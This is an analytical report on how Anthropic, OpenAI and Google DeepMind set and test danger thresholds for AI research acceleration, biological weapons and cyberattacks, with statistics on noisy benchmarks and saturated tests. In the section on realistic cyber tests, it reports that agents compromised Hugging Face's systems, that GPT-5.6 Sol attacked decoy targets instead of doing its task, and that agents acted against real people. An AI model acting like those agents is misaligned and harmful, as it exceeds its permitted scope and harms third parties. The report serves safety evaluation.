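Zinner points out that the two Anthropic documents of 9 and 10 November can both be true, although they look contradictory. The system card covers one released model, while the filing concerns the company's future progress. This difference follows from the new threshold, which is based on the pace of progress rather than on whether a model can replace a researcher. That pace depends on all of a company's models, staff and computers, so the system card for one model is a poor place to decide whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

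Anthropic's reliance on expected progress was the more cautious choice. Suppose progress continued at its old rate for six months and then became twice as fast. The average rate over that year would be only 1.5 times the old one, and a company that waited for the yearly average to reach 2 times the old rate would recognise the doubling a full year late. But outsiders can hardly check a forecast about unreleased models. METR saw forecasts for one future model, yet it disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

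Anthropic may have had a commercial reason to say it was near the threshold, as well as the usually suspected motive to rule it out. It was preparing to sell shares, and 杨 (2026) observed in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* that such disclosures support its claim to a technical lead while warning investors of new safety constraints. In the 2 November filing, Anthropic also told investors that it had no plans to let Claude design and build future frontier models without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible.

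### A noisy estimate beside a sharp line

The measurable part of METR's case is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 until then. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

The best estimate is just below the threshold ratio of 2, and the interval extends far to either side. If we interpret the interval as a probability distribution, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. With an estimate of 1.9, METR would need a standard error about a fifth as large to show that the true ratio is below 2, which would take about 25 times as much independent data. Anthropic doesn't release models nearly often enough to provide that much data.

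The estimate is only about 1.5 index points a year below the threshold. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of posts on LessWrong, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, a doubled rate would be 30.5 points a year. Some internal models differ from public models of the same dates by slightly more than 1.5 points (1.6 to 1.7). dprkay takes these to be different versions of the same underlying models. Choosing one version over the other for the end of the trend could therefore decide whether Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold.

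The answer also depends on how an analyst treats the first Mythos model. METR rejected the idea that Mythos caused a single jump with progress otherwise unchanged. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos also fits the data quite well if the trend afterwards is 1.63 times as steep as before. On that reading, the apparent doubling of pace is a large one-off gain combined with a moderate acceleration.

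The cause of the jump matters as much as its size, because the policy excludes progress that comes from faster growth in computing power. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists several explanations for a single high score. Anthropic had been behind on the Epoch index and might have caught up. It might also have used an unusually large amount of computing power, since Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests a much larger model. Such an increase brings future progress forward but can't continue at the same rate. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos to human research.

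METR's view is compatible with this. It thought that other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI was causing most of the acceleration by October 2026. The public data cannot confirm this change in cause, because an index measures how capable models are, not why. Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI.

The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One explanation is that the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its later progress look too fast. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own results may be a better guide than the combined ones. Which explanation is correct matters more than the statistical error.

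The new measure avoids the ceiling that made the task suites uninformative. Anthropic's index still rose quickly after those suites had saturated, so it was still separating the company's strongest models. But the index needs benchmarks that are hard enough. If the newest models' scores bunched near the top and the index recorded only 90% of their recent gain, a true doubling of the pace of progress would appear as a ratio of 1.8. A ceiling on a task suite makes it impossible to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, whereas a ceiling on a measure of pace makes progress look slower and could lead a company to rule out a crossing that has happened.

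Noise is the larger problem at present. Under the formula in the earlier table, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to a speed-up in researchers' labour of 2.6 to 25 times. At the low end, a company uses AI as a very good assistant, while at the high end AI does nearly all the work. A single threshold in the middle of that range cannot reasonably be expected to settle how dangerous the situation is, and Anthropic was right not to wait until the estimate was clearly above 2. It would be better to attach lighter safeguards to a lower pace, such as 1.5, and reserve the strictest ones for a pace that is above 2 even by a cautious estimate.

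### OpenAI's wider spacing

OpenAI's framework sets two widely separated levels for the same danger, which it calls AI self-improvement. High is defined as one human-level assistant per researcher, which could at most roughly double a researcher's labour, corresponding to a pace of about 1.2. Critical can be defined as a fivefold speed-up that lasts for several months. That is a pace of 5, or a labour speed-up of about 81 times under the same assumptions. Anthropic's threshold lies between these two levels.

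METR's findings about Anthropic would be fairly easy to classify under OpenAI's definitions. Even the low end of METR's range, a pace of 1.3, is above what a single human assistant could provide, and the high end is well below the Critical level's pace of 5. Noise in the estimate matters much less when the thresholds are far from it. The Critical pace must also last for several months, which makes it harder for a single unusually large model to trigger that level.

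The drawback is a long stretch with no further trigger. Under OpenAI's definitions, a company could go from 1.3 to 4 times the 2024 pace without reaching a new level, as AI went from assisting researchers to doing most of the research. The requirement for several months of evidence matters more at such speeds. If the company needed three months to confirm that it had crossed the threshold of five times the 2024 pace, its models could by then be 15 months of progress past it, measured at the 2024 pace.

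High is also difficult to test once models are good. Judging it requires comparing how researchers work now with how they would have worked in 2024, and asking them has the same problems METR found in Anthropic's survey. OpenAI's record of how many research tasks its agents complete is more concrete, but researchers choose which tasks to hand over and will probably choose harder ones as the agents improve. The share completed could therefore stay flat while the agents became much more capable. OpenAI could avoid this by also testing each new model on a fixed sample of old tasks, though this would only work until models completed nearly all of them.

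## Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

AI models reached expert level on written biology tests before companies had better ones. By May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its strongest model had reached the threshold for help with known weapons. Decisions about weapons thresholds have since come to depend on trials with people and on the opinions of experts who try out the models.

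### Written tests at expert level

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test poses practical virology problems with text and images. Experts averaged 22.1%, and Anthropic used that average as its cut score. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it considered the test saturated because an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten the experts. The test could no longer help show that a model was below a capability threshold, even though models were still far from full marks. Mythos 5.1 scored only 58% in September 2026.

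The test doesn't reliably rank the strongest models either. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 (59% to 56%) on Anthropic's previous version of the test but lower (55% to 59%) on its recently updated version. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful.

Opus 4 also did well on other written tests. On LAB-Bench, a public test of knowledge for laboratory research, it matched or beat people on three of the four parts Anthropic used but scored far below them on the fourth, reading scientific figures. On a set of questions about unusual but harmless biological engineering, it averaged 45%. SecureBio's researchers expected experts to score about 10%, although nobody had yet measured how experts do.

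On one written test, Opus 4 still fell well short of the cut score of 27, beating experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons. But two earlier models had each scored 18, so the test showed no improvement over them, and Anthropic considered it unreliable because people graded the answers by hand.

### The Opus 4 decision

Anthropic's policy at the time required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. These protections were stronger defences against misuse and theft of the model.

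Anthropic ran a trial to measure how much its models helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven major developers with such a trial in July 2025.

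The table shows results for Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released at the same time. In the virology tasks, a model works through a long process by itself, and the scores are based on up to five attempts.

| Test | Anthropic's cut scores | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to the control group | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant extra risk from 5× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
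| Virology task 1 | Rule out below 0.50; rule in above 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Virology task 2 | Rule out below 0.50; rule in above 0.80 | 0.635 | 0.720 |

Opus 4's result in the planning trial was in the acceptable range, and every participant's plan contained critical failures, but Anthropic judged the result too close to 2.8 to rule out the threshold. The small sample supports that judgement. The control group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each with a stated uncertainty of 13 points. Even on the most favourable reading, in which the 13 points describe only the spread between individuals, nine people per group would give the ratio of the two averages a 95% interval of roughly 1.7 to 3.6, which includes 2.8.

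The trial also could not have shown more than a fourfold increase in scores, because the control group averaged 25% and perfect plans would have scored 100%. No model could have reached the 5× threshold, however dangerous it was. A better-informed control group would lower the maximum possible increase further.

The virology tasks were better designed for a decision because they had a middle zone in which Anthropic would seek more evidence. Sonnet 4 scored in that zone on both tasks, so Anthropic could not clear the model on those scores. It cleared Sonnet 4 on the wider evidence, including the 1.70× result in the planning trial and Deloitte's finding that the model performed much like Sonnet 3.7. But the trial used an earlier, probably less capable version of Sonnet 4, so the released model might have helped people more.

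Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a "precautionary, provisional action" and kept Sonnet 4 at the lower level. It was confident that neither model had reached the next threshold, which concerned help for state weapons programmes.

In September 2026, Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold for known weapons, and it kept its provisional answer of conservatively treating Mythos 5.1 as having passed. A company has less reason to settle whether a model needs safeguards once they are in place. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. The company also plans to retire another SecureBio test, whose grader can reject designs that might work and accept others that would not.

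### OpenAI's High classification

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The Future of Life Institute lists the same classification for GPT-5. OpenAI compared GPT-5's results with human and expert baselines, using tests that included unpublished questions on practical know-how and a set based on mistakes people had made in real laboratories.

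Other companies used some of the same material and reached different conclusions. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on a single-choice version of SecureBio's virology questions and parts of LAB-Bench, and placed the model below even its alert threshold for weapons. xAI tested Grok 4 on a text-only version of the Virology Capabilities Test but did not classify the model under a safety framework. The classifications may all have been reasonable, since the models and question formats differed. But they do not rank the models by danger, because each company decided for itself what a high score meant.

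### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Anthropic called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations, where making a weapon takes materials, persistence and practical skill as well as a written plan. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a test of practical skill. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices, randomly assigned to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, attempted five tasks in a real laboratory.

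In the AI group, 5.2% of participants (about four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. When the tasks were pooled, AI help multiplied success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

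The result is therefore compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit. For the core set as a whole, the two percentages imply an even wider interval, from about 0.2 to 2.8 times the internet group's success rate. The trial's results suggest that a tenfold increase is very unlikely for these models and novices, but they do not rule out a doubling.

An effect was hard to detect because nearly everyone failed the core set. Results bunched at the bottom, as models' results do on problems that are too hard for them. If AI help had doubled completion from 6.6% to 13.2%, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting it. The individual tasks were more informative because more people succeeded at them.

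This evidence does not show that the precautions of 2025 were unnecessary. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted them before it existed, and its upper limits would still have left room for concern. The planning trial and the laboratory trial also measured different things. A model could help a great deal with writing a plan but much less when a novice has to carry it out by hand.

The trial is weaker evidence about later models. A finding that one model gives little help may also apply to weaker models, but not to stronger ones. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic was releasing Opus 4.6. Users may also have become better at getting useful advice from models. If the main obstacle in the trial was manual skill, better advice might still make little difference, but if the novices failed because the models gave wrong or incomplete advice, newer models could help them much more.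 Only a new trial can distinguish these possibilities. Repeating the same tasks with a 2026 model would be especially useful, because the 2025 results could serve as a baseline.

### A narrower threshold for novel weapons

As it became impossible to rule out that models had reached the lower threshold, attention moved to the higher one, which Anthropic defined in 2025 as substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. When the company ruled out that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached it that November, Ryan Greenblatt objected that the decision seemed to rest mostly on a text-based trial whose result was extremely close to the cut score.

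If a result is just below a cut score and the errors are equally likely in either direction, the true value has almost an even chance of being above it. Greenblatt did agree that Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold, but this confidence came partly from assuming that the model was not much more capable than its predecessors and partly from outside evidence such as METR's time horizons. Greenblatt would have been much less sure based on Anthropic's system card alone. He recommended that third parties review the company's tests and reach their own judgment.

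Anthropic changed the threshold in 2026 and called the change a clarification. The old definition focused on help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new one, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace the world-leading specialists whom a team would otherwise need. Anthropic's August risk report lists the new definition among the policy changes since the previous report. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, attributes the change to version 3.3 of the policy in its entry *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

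Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new definition covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts and leaves out other ways it might help. For example, a model might let a team that already has such an expert work several times as fast, which would make the team more dangerous.

The threshold's wording mattered for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That finding would be hard to reconcile with ruling out a threshold about helping capable teams, but it is compatible with ruling out one about replacing the best specialists. The new definition has the advantage of naming a specific obstacle, because experts can more easily judge whether a model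 overcomes that obstacle than whether its help is "substantial". Anthropic also restricted access to the model's advanced biology abilities without waiting for it to cross the threshold.

### How Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1

Anthropic evaluated Mythos 5.1 using sessions with experts, an exercise for teams of biologists and two automated tests. It considers automated tests necessary but insufficient for models this capable, so it based its threshold decision on the expert sessions and the team exercise.

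The experts rated models from 0 to 4, where 3 means help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist and 4 means rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biology experts gave the new model a median rating of 2, and those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model no higher than Mythos 5. No expert has yet given any model a 4, the rating closest to the threshold's wording.

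The team exercise came closer to testing substitution directly. Five biologists with doctorates, two of them specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, each worked with an expert in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to devise a defence for a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

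Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that generalists had mostly overcome the gap with specialists in this scenario, though specialists still noticed technical details that the model missed. Every team used the model, so the exercise cannot show how large the gap would have been without it. There were also only five teams, and a specialist with a doctorate is not necessarily one of the world's best.

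Mythos 5.1 was already at or near the top of the human range on the first automated test, which required it to predict and design biological sequences from a small set of measurements. Its prediction score was above the 90th percentile of 57 people from the leading edge of the American job market in this field, and one of its eight attempts beat the best of them. Anthropic has begun reporting two additional measures on this test because they separate recent models better than the original ones, but it has not set a level of concern for either. The second test has no human baseline, but Mythos 5.1 beat the reference software.

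Anthropic concluded that four weaknesses kept the model below the threshold:

- It rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and tended to return to the same design however they prompted it.
- It accepted a user's framing too readily, gave overoptimistic plans and missed how errors add up over a long project.
- It sometimes misrepresented the findings of papers, although it almost never invented a citation.
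- Its estimates and laboratory plans were often too confident or ignored practical limits.

This evidence is informative because a substitute for a leading specialist would need the abilities that the model lacked. However, it depends on how well the tests elicited the model's abilities. The experts used the helpful-only version, which Anthropic suspected showed these weaknesses more strongly than the released version, and the company acknowledged that this modestly reduced its confidence. Better tools and prompts also helped somewhat, though the model still lacked new ideas even with sustained effort.

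An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold but criticised the determination for relying heavily on a few experts. Fewer than ten may have taken part, and only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had given the model too little computing budget on the sequence test, and estimated that the human participants had two to ten times as many resources as the model. AISI found that larger token budgets can raise scores considerably, so the model's high result on that test may still understate its ability.

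The reviewers' greatest concern was that Anthropic had not disclosed any third-party assessment of these capabilities, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to test for other risks. An outside assessor could at least examine the unpublished data behind the experts' ratings. This would be particularly useful because readers can't repeat the sessions and the company withholds some details for good reason.

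### Modest steps from an uncertain start

Three weeks after Mythos 5.1, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and again ruled out the higher threshold. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and had not improved on "several" of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold. The company applied the same expanded safeguards.

The comparison is reasonable for a model released so soon afterwards, but small steps can add up, and this chain of comparisons began with Mythos 5, for which the decision was already close. The word "several" also leaves open whether Opus 5.5 had improved on the other weaknesses, which would matter if a model must overcome all of them to cross the threshold.

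Anthropic had been wary of this kind of reasoning in 2025, when Opus 4 did about as well as its predecessor on the questions about harmless biological engineering. Anthropic treated this as only weak evidence that the model had not crossed the threshold, because such comparisons can have a "frog-boiling effect" in which gradual changes hide a crossing.

For Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic again relied on exercises with human participants. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Sixteen participants worked on a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, and another 16 worked on one about rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

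That increase looks more than modest. If both exercises lasted 16 hours, or about two working days, the estimated speed-up rose from roughly four times to more than seven in under two months. However, the figures are graders' guesses, and different tasks or participants could explain part of the change. The estimate of working days can keep rising as models improve, but the share of participants who considered the task impossible without the model was already 84%, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

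Other results suggested that the model had not crossed the threshold. No report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and a team of specialists wrote the highest-rated one. The model still cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. Teams also had trouble with the software around the model, which Anthropic did not necessarily blame on the model itself, so better software might have raised the scores.

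Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed that such a small improvement was unlikely to have crossed it, but he complained that the company had not stated what higher number would have changed its decision. He doubted that the method would give advance warning of a later model crossing the threshold.

In 2025, Anthropic said that it kept some of its thresholds and results for these weapons secret because they were sensitive, and that it shared the complete assessment with its outside testing partners. Sensitivity can justify withholding a numerical threshold from the public, but only if the company has set one.

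Anthropic could commit in advance to a pattern of results that would trigger the threshold, or at least a fuller investigation, without setting a single cut score, which would give false precision to the opinions of a few experts. Its rating scale already includes a 4 for help at the level of a world-leading expert, so it could state how many experts would have to give that rating, and on how many scenarios. It could also state what it would conclude if general teams with the model matched world-leading specialists working without it.

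## Thresholds for cyberattacks

Evaluators can test cyberattacks far more directly than biological weapons. Without a laboratory or volunteers, they can build a network, let a model attack it and usually see within a day or two whether the attack worked. When one kind of cyber test became too easy for models, evaluators could therefore replace it with a harder one within months. Models also find flaws in software that people actually use, and companies now count these discoveries as evidence.

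### From puzzles to networks

The table shows how scores rose on successive kinds of test. A hardened network is one whose builders have deliberately secured it against attack.

| Kind of test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition puzzles (Cybench) | 60%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93%, Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
| Weakly defended network (The Last Ones) | 3 of 10 runs, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 6 of 10 runs, newer version of Mythos Preview |
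| Hardened network (Zero Energy) | No runs, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 of 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
| Real software (FrontierCyber) | 34 of 226 challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol | 86 of 226 challenges, GPT-6 Astra |

Cybench is a public set of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles from four competitions. Anthropic ran 37 of them on Opus 4.6 and declared the test saturated. Anthropic had also added five network puzzles of its own, which it considers the most informative about catastrophic risk. Opus 4.6 solved all five within 30 attempts, so a stronger model could not score higher on them.

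Specialists may have reached the ceiling earlier. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater of the security company Armadin says its AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, after additional training and with help from human experts. By the end of 2025, the company considered those benchmarks "totally saturated". Armadin sells AI security testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion. OpenAI's best published puzzle score in November 2025 was only 76%, and elicitation may explain part of the difference.

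Evaluators moved on to cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack in many linked steps. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, has 32 steps. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), no model completed it before Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 runs soon afterwards. Ten runs are too few to show whether a model that succeeds three times is more capable than one that succeeds twice.

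AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also completed the institute's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs. No model had completed that range before. AISI noted that a model can become notably more capable between versions, without a new release. A company that tests only one version could miss such a gain.

These ranges were still much easier to attack than a well-protected company's network. The model started with access to the network, and AISI acknowledged that the ranges had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalty for setting off alerts. Completing one was therefore weak evidence that the model had reached a threshold for attacks on hardened targets.

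### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy to close part of that gap. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

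*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence, but they don't establish how well defended a network would have to be to stop the model. Zero Energy went from too hard to too easy within one generation of models, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero did not indicate how close its successor would come. Counting the steps a model completes, as AISI does on The Last Ones, can give an earlier warning than counting only complete attacks.

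Time and cost still separate the two models that solved the range. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per solution, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. Slater argues that new benchmarks should measure effort or cost for longer attacks, and these figures support that because they can keep falling after the success rate has reached 100%. However, lower token prices or faster computers would also reduce them, so they don't measure ability alone.

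AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The error makes it harder to judge how GPT-6.2 Astra would do against a network configured as intended, although real networks contain accidental errors too.

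### Flaws in real software

In FrontierCyber, a benchmark from the testing company Irregular, a model gets a security goal on a real, current software or hardware product, with no planted flaw or set route. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates by the difficulty the company had predicted for each challenge.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
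| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

FrontierCyber is far from saturated, since GPT-6 Astra failed 140 of the 226 challenges. But its difficulty labels don't reliably track how hard the challenges are for these models. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The scores of zero on Elite challenges show that these are harder, but not how much more capable a model would have to be to solve one.

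A saturated test can greatly understate improvement, as results on Irregular's older set of short, self-contained challenges show. GPT-6 Astra's average success rose from its predecessor's 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws. On evading detection, the two models scored 52% and 51%. A plain average of the three categories would have risen by only 7 percentage points, while the number of FrontierCyber challenges solved increased by a factor of two and a half.

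The flat result for evasion deserves more weight than it has in the overall scores. Models need this skill most when defenders are watching a network, and AISI has not tested it under those conditions in its ranges. Limited skill at evasion could therefore be what still prevents models from attacking a well-guarded company, though one set of challenges is too little evidence to be confident of this.

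### The risks of realistic tests

More realistic tests are also more dangerous to run. During an OpenAI cyber evaluation, agents compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later simulated the same kind of test with decoy targets. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the decoys instead of solving its task in 56% of the tests, while OpenAI saw no such attempts from GPT-6 Astra.

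AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in the institute's own testing. AISI had given agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring.

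Such controls are necessary, but they can make a range less realistic and therefore less informative. A model tested without internet access may score lower than it would if an attacker ran it with full access. Evaluators can build a harder network in five months, but they also need a safe place to run it.

### OpenAI's High and Critical decisions

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. It had prepared for this in December 2025, when it wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it expected its models' puzzle scores to keep rising rapidly.

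The puzzles were nearly saturated, which probably affected this decision by removing the easiest way to clear a model. OpenAI defaulted to precaution, so losing that evidence led to stronger safeguards. If OpenAI had required proof of danger instead, the same scores would have led to a release with ordinary safeguards.

Test saturation mattered less for the Critical level. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but that test uses known flaws, and OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of them in training. The company built a replacement from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In separate expert-led tests, Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

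OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company made its determination on 1 September and released the model two days later. It initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. It had started taking precautions when it could not rule the level out, so much of the practical response came before the formal determination.

To meet the first condition for Critical, a model must exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. The published expert tests cover two kinds of system, and OpenAI does not say how much the experts helped. Irregular also concluded that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In its own browser test, Astra broke in only when one of the browser's main protections was switched off.

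These findings do not necessarily contradict OpenAI's, because its experts may have got better performance from the model, and "fully hardened" may be a higher standard than "hardened". But given these findings, the public evidence for the first condition is weaker than the classification suggests.

Zero Energy is better evidence for the other condition, which is carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given a high-level goal. The models worked without human help, and AISI considered the results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical. Those results appeared three months after the first determination, so they are an outside check on it, though an outside test with active defenders would be a stronger check.

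In November, OpenAI classified both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical, the highest level in its framework (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026, quoted in Mowshowitz). The classification now has a ceiling too, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra get the same result even though the newer model took about a third as long to break into Zero Energy. A company in this position needs either a higher level or safeguards that get stronger as models within the top level become more capable.

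### Google DeepMind's alerts

A nearly saturated test can work well for Google DeepMind's alert thresholds. With the earlier test of 100 equally hard items, suppose that a model becomes dangerous at ability 4. If the company set an alert at 95 correct answers, it would miss a model at ability 4 about 1% of the time and flag a model at ability 2 about 2% of the time. The score would barely distinguish a flagged model at ability 3 from one at ability 4, but an early warning doesn't require that distinction.

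Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyber uplift, which gave a warning but did not change the determination. Such an alert is informative mainly the first time, because stronger successors will usually cross the threshold too. Later decisions then depend on the tests that follow the alert. If those tests also saturate, the company has the same problem OpenAI had in February, and it needs a rule for what to do when it can't rule out that a model has reached the capability level itself.

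The safety margin between the alert and danger levels also has to exceed the improvement from one model to the next. That improvement can be large, as it was from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy.

### Anthropic's judgement without a threshold

Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks and calls only for ongoing assessment. So when Opus 4.6 saturated Cybench, the company had no level to rule out, and the score did not change any determination.

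Anthropic strengthened its safeguards anyway, because the model was noticeably more capable than Opus 4.5 when staff used it to attack systems, and it was useful for finding flaws at scale. The company also had evidence of real misuse of AI, including extortion by criminals and a spying campaign that it attributed to a state-sponsored group. It added faster detection and considered blocking suspicious traffic in real time, though it expected blocking to hinder some legitimate security research.

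The same approach later led Anthropic to impose a much stronger restriction. It blocked cyber work in Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, and gave the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners. A company can take costly precautions without first deciding that a model has crossed a threshold.

Nothing in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required these precautions. In May 2026, the company still listed the cyber tests for Claude Opus 4.8 separately from the evaluations under that policy. If Anthropic had released the unrestricted model to everyone, outsiders could have called the decision reckless but could not have shown that it broke a stated cyber threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release Opus 4.6 but made a broader complaint about its assessment, saying that Anthropic's process was "breaking down".

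Both OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to their models' strongest cyber abilities. OpenAI's written levels make its decision easier to check, even where the evidence is incomplete. Anthropic avoided a dispute over which score would cross a threshold, but outsiders have no such commitment to hold it to. It could add a threshold based on demonstrated attacks instead of a test score, which would still be usable after any one benchmark saturated.

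### Whether real discoveries have a ceiling

Searching real software for unknown flaws comes closer than any benchmark to a test without a maximum score, because new software keeps appearing and a model that has found a thousand flaws can still find another. A confirmed discovery is also strong evidence of a particular ability, because an unknown flaw cannot have leaked into the model's training data as a published puzzle can.

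However, a find is stronger evidence of capability when its target is well defended. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials. These incidents show that models can breach weakly defended systems, but they add little evidence about whether models can breach the hardened systems described in OpenAI's Critical level.

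Lists of discovered flaws usually leave out the failed attempts. A model that finds ten flaws in 20 attempts is far more capable than one that needs 20,000, but a list of ten flaws would look the same for both. FrontierCyber counts every challenge, including the unsolved ones, so its results are more useful for a threshold decision than a longer list of flaws with no record of the attempts.

The total number of flaws found is also a poor measure of progress, because maintainers fix flaws between searches. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that a model could find, and each search has a 50% chance of finding each one. The first search would find about 50. Once maintainers had fixed those, an equally capable model would find only about 25 of the remaining 50, as if ability had halved. Searching more programs or spending more on each search would raise the total without any gain in ability.

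Evaluators can compare two models more fairly by giving both the same frozen versions of the software, as Irregular did with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. But once vendors publish the flaws in those versions, later models may learn about them in training, so the evaluator has to collect new flaws, as OpenAI did with ExploitBench. A company could still compare its old and new models by running both on each new set.

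Finding real flaws is much stronger evidence that a model has crossed a threshold than failing to find them is evidence that it has not. A model that finds none may still have a dangerous ability, because its budget may have been too small or the software may have had no flaws of the kind it was looking for.

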